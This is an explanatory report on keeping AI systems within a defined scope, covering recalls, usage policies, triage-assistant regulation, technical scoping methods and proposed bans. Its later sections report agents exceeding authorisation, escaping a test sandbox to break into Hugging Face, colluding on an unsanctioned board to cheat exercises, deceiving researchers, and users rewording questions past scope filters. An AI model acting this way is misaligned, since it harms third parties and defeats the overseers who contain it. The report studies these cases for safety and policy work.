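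In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, concluded that Autosteer's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to a software update. The update still let drivers use Autosteer off the highways it was meant for, but it added checks for drivers who did so, made warnings more prominent, and temporarily suspended access for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

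NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes before closing its investigation in April 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part, and described a critical gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update were still crashing, and the agency soon listed 20 such cases. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. *Consumer Reports* tested an updated car and found that a driver could still use Autosteer with the cabin camera covered.

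These counts show that many people will use a product outside its stated conditions if it still works there, even at the risk of their own lives, though they don't measure Autosteer's crash rate per mile or whether the update reduced it. Tesla's cars could usually identify the type of road from maps and cameras, so the company had a practical way to enforce the limit, but it chose weaker measures. The product's name was also a problem, and in December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had misled customers by marketing the system as "Autopilot".

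An operational design domain is easier to enforce than a limit on the use of a language model. A car can check its speed and position many times a second, and "on this highway, in daylight, below 40 miles an hour" has a fairly clear meaning. The meaning of "for triage only" is unclear, because a nurse who asks whether a patient's new tablets could explain a slow pulse might be asking about triage or about treatment.

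### Usage policies

Companies that sell access to general models also set limits through usage policies, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with a model. The company writes the policy and can usually change it. The policy binds only that company's customers, and the normal penalty for breaking it is losing access. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, for example, forbids using its services to give individual medical advice without the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional.

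The policy can also matter in law, because the Commission would count it as evidence of the intended purpose. But a supplier can enforce its policy only if it is willing to lose customers and can see what they are doing, which may not be possible once they run the model on their own computers.

A government customer can contest a supplier's limits on use, as the US Department of Defense did in early 2026. Its agreement with Anthropic did not allow it to use Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for either excluded use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI made possible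 in surveillance.

Anthropic refused to remove the exclusions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order and the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law.

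Anthropic's policy gave it grounds to refuse. But the department could turn to another supplier, and the government could punish Anthropic in ways that most customers could not. The department also had a reasonable objection, since in a democracy elected governments normally decide what the military may do. If people want to ban certain uses of general models for everyone, a law would be more dependable than one company's contract because it would apply to all suppliers, regardless of their bargaining power.

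### The triage assistant under each set of rules

The cheapest way to build a triage assistant is to give a general model a paragraph of instructions. The European Commission's draft lists a system that prioritises emergency patients as high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment. The assistant's supplier would legally be its provider and would have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. The company that trained the underlying model would keep its own duties. If that company also sold the assistant, the Commission's AI Office would normally supervise both the model and the assistant. Otherwise, a national authority would supervise the assistant.

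If the assistant assesses patients clinically, it is probably a medical device too. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) concludes that the assistant's supplier would have to comply with both device law and the AI Act. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer interviewed in Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026), expects this burden to fall, because the Commission can now remove AI Act requirements that device law already covers. The start date for the duties is less clear if the assistant is both a triage system and a medical device, because the two categories have different start dates.

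Device law also requires the supplier to identify the product's risks and reduce them. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a specialised language model fits this approach badly because it keeps its general capabilities. The supplier of a form with six inputs can work through the ways it might fail, but the supplier of a general model deployed for a narrow purpose has to consider anything a nurse might type.

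In the United States, the assistant would probably need FDA authorisation. Although it advises professionals, the exemption for decision support is unlikely to apply because emergency triage is time-critical. A hospital could avoid the authorisation process by letting its nurses ask an ordinary chatbot about patients. The nurses would then be doing triage with a less tested product that its maker had not offered for that purpose. Strict rules for scoped products can therefore push users towards unscoped ones, unless the regulator also acts against general chatbots.

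Neither system of device regulation normally requires a supplier to make other uses impossible, whereas California requires this for self-driving vehicles. A supplier could still choose to limit the assistant to adults who have just arrived at one hospital and whose vital signs are on record, and have the software pass every other case to a nurse without a recommendation. The table shows how the rules would treat four situations. The entries are inferences from the rules, and the EU column assumes that the high-risk duties already apply.

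| Situation | EU AI Act | US device law | Built-in operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse uses the assistant to sort adult patients | The supplier has the provider's duties, and the hospital must follow the instructions | The supplier needs authorisation for this use | The assistant gives a recommendation |
| A nurse asks it for a drug dose | The supplier should have planned for this as foreseeable misuse | The nurse does not break device law, but the supplier may if it encouraged the use | The assistant declines |
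| The hospital uses it to rank job applicants | The hospital probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system | Device law does not cover this use | The assistant declines |
| The supplier advertises it to patients at home | The intended purpose changes, and the supplier has to assess the system again | The supplier needs a new authorisation, and the exemption for professionals cannot apply | The supplier has to redefine the conditions and test the assistant in them |

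The last column depends on software that can recognise a request outside its operating conditions. A few lines of code can check for a missing blood pressure reading or check a patient's age. To screen a free-text question about a drug dose, the supplier would need a filter that can interpret the question, and a determined user may find wording that gets past it.

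## Technical means of holding a deployed model to its scope

The supplier of a triage assistant built on a general model has five main ways to keep it to triage. The table lists them in order, from the most dependent on the model's own compliance to the least.

| Method | In the triage assistant | If the model does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | A paragraph tells the model to answer only triage questions | The nurse gets an off-topic answer |
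| Fine-tuning to decline | The supplier trains the model on examples of refusing other requests | The nurse gets an off-topic answer, though this should happen less often |
| Classifiers | A separate program checks each request before the model answers, and each answer before the nurse sees it | The classifier can still block the answer, if it recognises the problem |
| Restricted tools and permissions | The assistant can read one patient's record but cannot send email or open web pages | The model can attempt a forbidden action, but the surrounding software should not carry it out |
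| Fixed outputs | The software accepts only a level from 1 to 5 | The nurse still sees a level from 1 to 5 |

### Instructions

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well written instructions work alone. They wrote 21 sets of instructions, each giving a model one job, such as helping a bank's customers or scheduling medical appointments. The instructions listed what the assistant should and should not answer, with examples and a standard refusal. Each assistant then received 50 relevant questions and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers also used a language model to disguise every exam question as something relevant to the assistant's job. These are some of the results in English:

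| Model | Relevant questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Mistral was the best of these open models at refusing disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of relevant questions. Two of the commercial models did well on all three measures, and newer models may do better. Lei and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove an assistant will stay in scope, because they could still get leading commercial models to answer an off-topic programming question.

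One failure also made others more likely. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions, but after it had answered one, it refused only 3% of those that followed in the same conversation. Starting a new conversation for each patient would limit this problem in a triage assistant.

The researchers then added a reminder after every user message, telling the model to go back to its instructions. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still answered 98% of relevant ones. But the same reminder cut the share of relevant questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered from 97% to 57%, and the share that Mistral answered in Hindi from 67% to 19%. A supplier therefore has to test the reminder's wording on the exact model and in every language its customers use.

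### Fine-tuning and classifiers

In an earlier study, *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tried to confine a small general model, Mistral-7B, to mathematics and programming exercises, comparing instructions with methods that require training. For training, they used examples of these exercises and of six kinds of task to refuse, such as summarising articles and writing stories. They then tested the model on those six kinds of task and on other kinds.

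| Method | Permitted requests refused | Six listed kinds of task refused | Other off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit breaking | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |

Preference training pairs a better and a worse response to each request and trains the model to favour the better one. Circuit breaking is the unlearning method described earlier, applied here to off-topic requests instead of hazardous text. A probe is a small classifier that accepts or rejects requests based on the internal activity of an unchanged model.

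After fine-tuning, the model almost perfectly distinguished the permitted exercises from the six kinds of off-topic task covered in training, but it still answered about half of other off-topic requests. It seems to have learned to recognize those six kinds of task more than the scope of its own job. In other experiments, fine-tuning worked much better when the examples of refusals were more varied. This should help a supplier that has a long list of things nurses might ask, although no list will cover everything.

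The models in this study were small even at the time and are now old, and the results depended heavily on which tasks were permitted. When Yunis and colleagues reversed the experiment, permitting the six kinds of language task and forbidding the exercises, the probe rejected 19% of permitted requests.

### A filter with a million requests a day

Even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes if it handles enough requests. Suppose hospitals send a supplier's assistant a million requests a day and 2% are out of scope. The number of mistakes of each kind is:

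let through = requests × share out of scope × miss rate

wrongly refused = requests × (1 − share out of scope) × false-refusal rate

With an error rate of 1% in both directions, the filter lets through 200 of the 20,000 out-of-scope requests and refuses 9,800 of the 980,000 legitimate ones. It correctly refuses 19,800 requests, so about a third of its refusals are mistakes.

| Case | Out of scope | Miss rate | False-refusal rate | Let through | Wrongly refused |
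|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 1% | 1% | 200 | 9,800 |
| Stricter filter | 2% | 0.1% | 5% | 20 | 49,000 |
| Looser filter | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 980 |
| Better-behaved users | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 10 | 9,990 |
| The 2024 probe, on exercises | 2% | 7% | 4% | 1,400 | 39,200 |

The error rates for the stricter and looser filters are invented, but the pattern is typical. A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the supplier chooses the score at which to refuse. Moving that threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

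In the fourth case, where almost everyone uses the assistant properly, more than nine in ten refusals are mistakes, even though the filter is as accurate as before. Nurses would probably come to see it as a nuisance, and the supplier would be under pressure to loosen it.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Giving a nurse a poem does little harm, while wrongly refusing a triage question could delay a patient's care, so the looser filter is better for most off-topic requests. For help with attacking computer networks, though, even 20 answers a day may be too many. A supplier can run a loose filter for scope in general and a strict one for a short list of dangerous subjects, but it then tolerates a good deal of ordinary off-topic use.

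These totals also hold only if users don't adapt. If a filter misses 1% of out-of-scope requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A supplier therefore needs to notice when one account is refused many times.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

A chatbot that goes off topic produces text, but an agent acts through software tools and can delete files or send messages. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent did more than its user authorised, and expands them into 286 test tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum.

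The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible to see whether agents would hold back without being stopped. They ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high).

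In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained a malicious instruction (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often than the rest (14.0% compared with 21.6%), though this is only a correlation. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers counted only forbidden actions they had specified in advance.

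Asking a person to approve each action is a weak safeguard if the agent asks too often. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated.

The alternative is to enforce permissions in the software around the model. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, and an agent passed a pair only if it handled both correctly. With no information about who was allowed to do what, agents passed 5.8% of pairs and carried out both requests in 55%. When the researchers labelled the source of each piece of information and listed the user's permissions, the pass rate rose to 49%.

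Siu and colleagues also calculated what would happen if outside software blocked every unauthorised action. The pass rate would reach only 63%, because the agents still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests. The researchers conclude that permission checks belong outside the model. These checks would not make an agent carry out authorised requests, which a hospital also needs.

The triage assistant's permissions could let it read the record of the patient at the desk and do nothing else. This rule requires no judgement about what counts as triage. But it doesn't restrict what the assistant writes, and even an assistant with no tools can write a phishing email for somebody to copy and send.

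### One answer out of five

A supplier can hold a language model to its scope by restricting it to a fixed set of outputs. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the supplier's software can discard all of them except the digits 1 to 5, then display the most probable of the five. Even if a nurse asks for a poem, the screen shows one of those digits. A choice among five options carries at most log₂5, or about 2.3 bits of information, which is far too little for an email or a computer program.

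The software should probably have a sixth option, "not a triage question", because a nurse who asked about a drug dose might otherwise mistake the triage number for an answer. The model would have to choose that option correctly, but even a mistaken output would be limited to one of the six options. The supplier could also offer a set of prewritten explanations, so that the nurse has some basis for overruling the recommendation.

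This design keeps a general system's ability to read free text but gives the assistant almost as few ways to respond as the fixed-input tool that Levin and colleagues studied. The number can still be wrong, and restricting the output does not address the effect of stigmatising details that the UT Southwestern experiment found. The supplier also gives up much of what makes a language model attractive, including its ability to answer follow-up questions.

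### Doctorow's argument about appliances

All five methods can leave a capable general model inside a restricted product. In *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), the writer Cory Doctorow objected to a similar arrangement in ordinary computers.

Doctorow compares a general-purpose computer to a wheel. The computer can run any program, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those that somebody wants to forbid. Nobody knows how to make a wheel that is useless to bank robbers but still works for everyone else either, so legislators would not demand one. They can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. Legislators tend to think of a computer as a car and its programs as removable features like the phone.

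A company that wants to sell a music player or a games console therefore starts with a complete computer and adds software that stops the owner from running anything else. Doctorow describes such an appliance as a full computer with spyware, "not a stripped-down computer". The software has to work against the owner, who might otherwise remove it. Sony, for example, put copy-prevention software on six million music CDs, and the software hid itself from the owners of the computers it ran on. Doctorow predicted that attempts to control computers would keep leading to hidden software like this, and that attempts to control the internet would lead to surveillance and censorship.

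Much of this applies to scoped systems. The triage assistant is a general model with refusals added, and its filter has to process everything nurses type, including patient details. If the hospital runs a downloaded model on its own computers, its staff can delete the instructions and switch off the filter. To prevent that, a supplier would need the kind of locks Doctorow criticises.

The comparison is weaker when the supplier runs the model on its own computers. The filter can operate openly there, and users cannot remove it, so nobody has to install anything hidden on the hospital's machines. The hospital may also want the restriction, whereas Doctorow mainly objects to devices that disobey their owners.

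The argument also fails for models that lack the ability in the first place, so Doctorow's appliance describes scoped systems well but not narrow ones. A computer that can run one program can run any other, given enough memory, but a model's abilities come from its training and vary by subject. O'Brien and colleagues produced general models with little knowledge of hazardous biology, and Comet has no knowledge outside medicine.

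AI is also harder to confine than the computers Doctorow wrote about, because an AI agent can look for a way around its own restrictions, while on those computers people had to find one.

### Agents that exceeded their tasks in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had given the agents hacking exercises in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents escaped and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined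 the attack.

The agents were mostly trying to pass their exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face might be outside its intended scope, so stating the scope more clearly would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

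The break-in also exposes a weakness in outside controls. They work without the model's cooperation, but only if the software has no flaws that the model can find and exploit. The better a general model is at hacking, the harder it is to confine, even if its assigned task has nothing to do with hacking, while a model trained only on medical codes doesn't pose this problem.

Other companies' models have also exceeded their scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

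In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests, according to press reports relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

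Anthropic has published more detailed figures on how often its own models overstep. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) and placed something useful for the task outside each one. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that across more than 1,700 scenarios, the newest models reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of cases. They went on to use what they found without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models behaved better.

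Written instructions that described the sandbox and its limits, and told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission, cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. Adding a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each action reduced unauthorised use to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. The scenarios were artificial, so these figures do not estimate how often this happens in real use. Anthropic cautions that such measures cannot replace a properly configured sandbox.

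## Liability, licences and bans that would enforce narrowness

A supplier has little reason to narrow its product if an unrestricted general model sells better. A law could change that by making general systems more expensive or by banning them. Liability and extra testing raise a system's cost but still let the developer sell it. A licensing requirement falls between these measures and a ban, because the system is illegal until the developer produces enough evidence for a regulator to approve it.

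Wrongly classifying a narrow model as general-purpose does more harm under a ban than under a rule that raises costs. If this happens to a driving model, the carmaker pays for extra tests or insurance under such a rule, but under a ban it has to scrap the model and its engineers may face prosecution. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, therefore separates AI that governments must prohibit from AI that they must manage. He thinks prohibitions need definitions as crisp as possible, and he would use prohibitions mainly against a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Powerful general systems already exist and include many unclear cases, so he would have strong institutions manage them.

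Aguirre's essay, a bill in the US Congress, a bill in California and a draft international agreement combine these tools in different ways. None of the four is law, and only some reward a developer for keeping its system narrow.

### Aguirre's caps, liability and tiers

Aguirre would first have developers report, in a standard form, how much computation they use to train AI models and to run them. Governments would then impose hard caps on both. The training cap is meant to stop models from becoming too powerful, and the running cap to stop them from operating too quickly.

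A running cap is the harder of the two to design. A language model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50 tokens a second uses about 10¹³ FLOP per second. Serving 100,000 separate users at that speed takes 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and so does running a team of 100,000 copies on one project. A cap on a company's total would treat the chatbot and the team alike, although only the team could do years of human work in days.

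Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips. He compares them to enriched uranium, because large amounts of AI computation are also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Unlike uranium, chips can contain security features. A government could license a chip for a certain amount of computation, after which it would need new permission. It could also restrict which other chips each one connects to, which would limit cluster size and help with the problem of the 100,000 copies. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so a government would not have to find and supervise every AI developer. But developers can escape a local prohibition by moving abroad, so Aguirre thinks the prohibited cases need international agreement.

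A training cap can stop general models from growing, but it doesn't make them any narrower. Caps allow narrow systems only because most of them need less computation. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of Aguirre's range for the leading models of early 2025, the largest Comet model would be far below it, but every general model within that range would also remain legal.

Liability is the part of the plan that most directly favours limited systems. Aguirre would apply strict liability to developers of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Those developers would have to pay for harm however careful they had been, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the person harmed has to show that the developer was careless. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would have a safe harbour, an exemption for anyone who meets stated conditions.

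A rough calculation shows how this could affect a supplier:

expected yearly liability = chance of harm in a year × damages × chance that the supplier has to pay

Suppose a supplier sells hospitals an agent that orders tests and assigns beds without asking anyone. The figures in this example are invented. The agent runs on a general model and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. If injured patients could prove carelessness in one case in five, the expected liability would be $100,000 a year under negligence law and $500,000 under strict liability.

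The supplier could instead train a narrow model, which would add $300,000 a year to its costs and cut the risk to 1 in 100,000. Or it could keep the general model and pay $80,000 a year for a nurse to approve each action, which would halve the original risk. Both versions would qualify for the safe harbour, so ordinary negligence law would still apply.

| Version of the agent | Yearly cost under negligence law | Yearly cost under strict liability with safe harbours |
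|---|---|---|
| General model, acting alone | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Narrow model, acting alone | $301,000 | $301,000 |
| General model, with a nurse's approval | $130,000 | $130,000 |

The new rule would give this supplier a reason to change its product, but not to train a narrow model, because adding a nurse's approval is cheaper and removes the autonomy from the dangerous combination. That could satisfy Aguirre, who accepts some general-purpose AI if people control it. Someone who wants fewer general models would need a safe harbour that depends on generality alone. Even on Aguirre's terms, a court would have to check that the approval was more than a formality.

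The example also assumes that the supplier can pay $500 million. A company with only $50 million cannot lose more than that, so strict liability would add an expected cost of just $50,000 a year for the general model acting alone, and that version would again be the cheapest. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive for harms that insurers are willing to cover. It would not work for the worst harms Aguirre describes, such as the loss of human control over AI, because nobody would be left in a position to sue, which is a good reason to combine liability with caps.

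Finally, Aguirre would sort systems into tiers by risk. Developers of the most capable and dangerous systems would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before building them and again before releasing them. Less powerful or more specialised systems would get lighter oversight. This would amount to licensing, and it goes further than the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which require documents and tests but not permission. It would also give developers a more reliable incentive to specialise than the safe harbour does, as long as regulators assess the underlying model and not just the product. National regulators would run the tiers at first, and an international system would follow.

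### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban some AI systems. They announced it on 3 September 2026, published the full proposal on 23 September, and introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493.

The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. The early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. It also covered systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. In the full bill, the first part of the definition required a system to exceed human cognitive ability, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The second part also mentioned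 the destruction of humanity.

With "match" removed, the first part of the definition no longer covers systems that only equal people. But the bill still needs a standard of human ability, and its sponsors have not decided whether that means an average person, a typical professional or the best specialist in each field. A general model in 2026 could outperform an average person in dozens of subjects and fall short of the best specialist in most of them.

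Most narrow systems would stay legal because they don't meet the breadth requirement. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures better than any person but does nothing else. The early summary's phrase about easy modification works against scoped systems. For example, a general model behind a triage form might look narrow to a nurse, but the supplier can remove the form in minutes.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", even if they are narrow. Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and having any one of them makes a system illegal. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,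 Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

A narrow system can have one of these traits. A program that only finds and exploits software flaws would be illegal. A poker program deceives people when it bluffs, so a literal reading of the clause would cover it, though a court would probably not apply it that way. A DNA model trained on viruses might count if it gave real help with a weapon. So this part of the bill limits hazardous capabilities but does little to enforce narrowness. It would affect general models most, because they are most likely to have several of the traits.

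The ban applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, including a company that only uses it internally. A supplier could not avoid the ban by declaring a purpose or setting a usage policy. If a triage assistant ran on a model that could break into computer networks, the assistant would be illegal even if nobody ever used it for that. A hospital that downloaded the model would possess it, and one that rented access might be deploying it.

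The bill would also impose a pause and then a form of licensing on systems that do not break the ban. Developers of advanced AI would have to stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call reports that companies would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before releasing a system to the public. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

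The plans could become the legal documents that contain training specifications. A hospital supplier, for example, could state its model's data, objective, outputs, starting weights and computation, and the department could approve a clinical-only model quickly but examine a general one at length. But the bill leaves most of this to the department. If the department asked only about safety measures, developers could submit plans for models as broad as they liked. Even a model with a detailed plan would still need approval before release, because a model trained exactly as planned can gain abilities nobody expected.

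People who violate the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

#### The sponsors' case

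The sponsors argue that AI companies have shown they cannot control what they build. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites OpenAI's runaway agents of July 2026 and notes that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It says Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems.

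Sanders and Casar also say that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have not taken meaningful steps to honour their own promises. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, if the technology outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI said they would halt development in similar circumstances. Casar has said that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck, and told reporters that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

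Some employees of AI companies agree. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

These arguments support strong control over the most capable general systems, but they do not show that the six traits are the right place to draw the line. A failure to contain agents during a test, for instance, might justify a law on containment and outside inspection that left the models legal.

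#### Does the bill reach too far?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, perhaps even of several years. But he thinks a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad, and that the United States is guaranteed to fall behind if it acts alone. He also calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI against human performance, and worries that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. He wants more attention paid to the harms AI is already causing.

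Marcus was responding to the early summary. The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" removes some of the breadth he objected to, but it does not address the measurement problem, and the list of precursors adds breadth elsewhere. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American ban would not depend on them, so his worry about acting alone still applies.

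Marcus instead recommends wording that Aguirre published around the same time. It would let developers continue with narrowly scoped tools, and with systems they can reasonably expect to be well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Before building systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to show a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient.

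This licence explicitly exempts narrow tools, which the Sanders-Casar definition does only indirectly. Marcus likes it because it gives companies a standard to meet, while only Congress could undo a permanent ban. It has two weaknesses as a rule about narrowness. "Narrowly-scoped" could describe a general model instructed to do one job, so a statute would have to say whether it means the model or the product. The comparison with the current frontier could also become looser over time. If one licensed developer built a much more capable model, everyone else could build models without a licence that would previously have needed one, because they would now be well below the frontier.

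Schlangen objects in Reason that the bill would ban AI that people already use. The sponsors themselves said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list of precursors. Whether current models "greatly accelerate" AI research is debatable. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But the word "automate" has no qualifier like "greatly". Schlangen also points out that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly building better ones) only once and never defines it.

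Schlangen seems to be right, judging by the bill's wording. OpenAI's own description of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability would be enough to make that model illegal. The sponsors may not see this as a flaw, since they think companies have already gone too far. Their early summary also has the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that some existing models could be kept in a reduced form. That would rely on changing finished models, which O'Brien and colleagues found much less durable than filtering the training data.

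The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. A developer training a very large general model knows that it may learn to hack, because earlier ones did, while a developer training a model on medical codes has no reason to expect this. The recklessness standard would therefore make general training legally riskier than training for one domain, even though the bill never mentions breadth in connection with the precursors. It might also frighten developers of harmless mid-sized models, who cannot be sure what a prosecutor would think they should have foreseen.

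Cappelletti expects the bill to struggle in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, and he thinks it might attract some Republicans. Such a bill would forbid one use of AI but do little to limit how many things a model can do.

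*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar proposal in Britain. The proposal's supporters mainly cite national security. In a speech reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, one of them warned that a superintelligence developed in Britain would be a rogue power inside the country's data centres, under nobody's command. The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

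### California's waiting period

California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) would let developers build and sell general models but limit what they do with new ones. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two campaign groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project.

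In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the bill's two main rules, which would take effect on 1 April 2027. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it.

The more unusual rule is a waiting period for frontier models, which the bill defines as foundation models (in common usage, models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For a set time after the weights of such a model last changed, its developer could use it only for further training of that model, evaluating it, serving it to customers, and safety and security work. The developer could not use the model to automate its own frontier AI research, or use anything the model produced to materially improve the architecture or training of frontier models.

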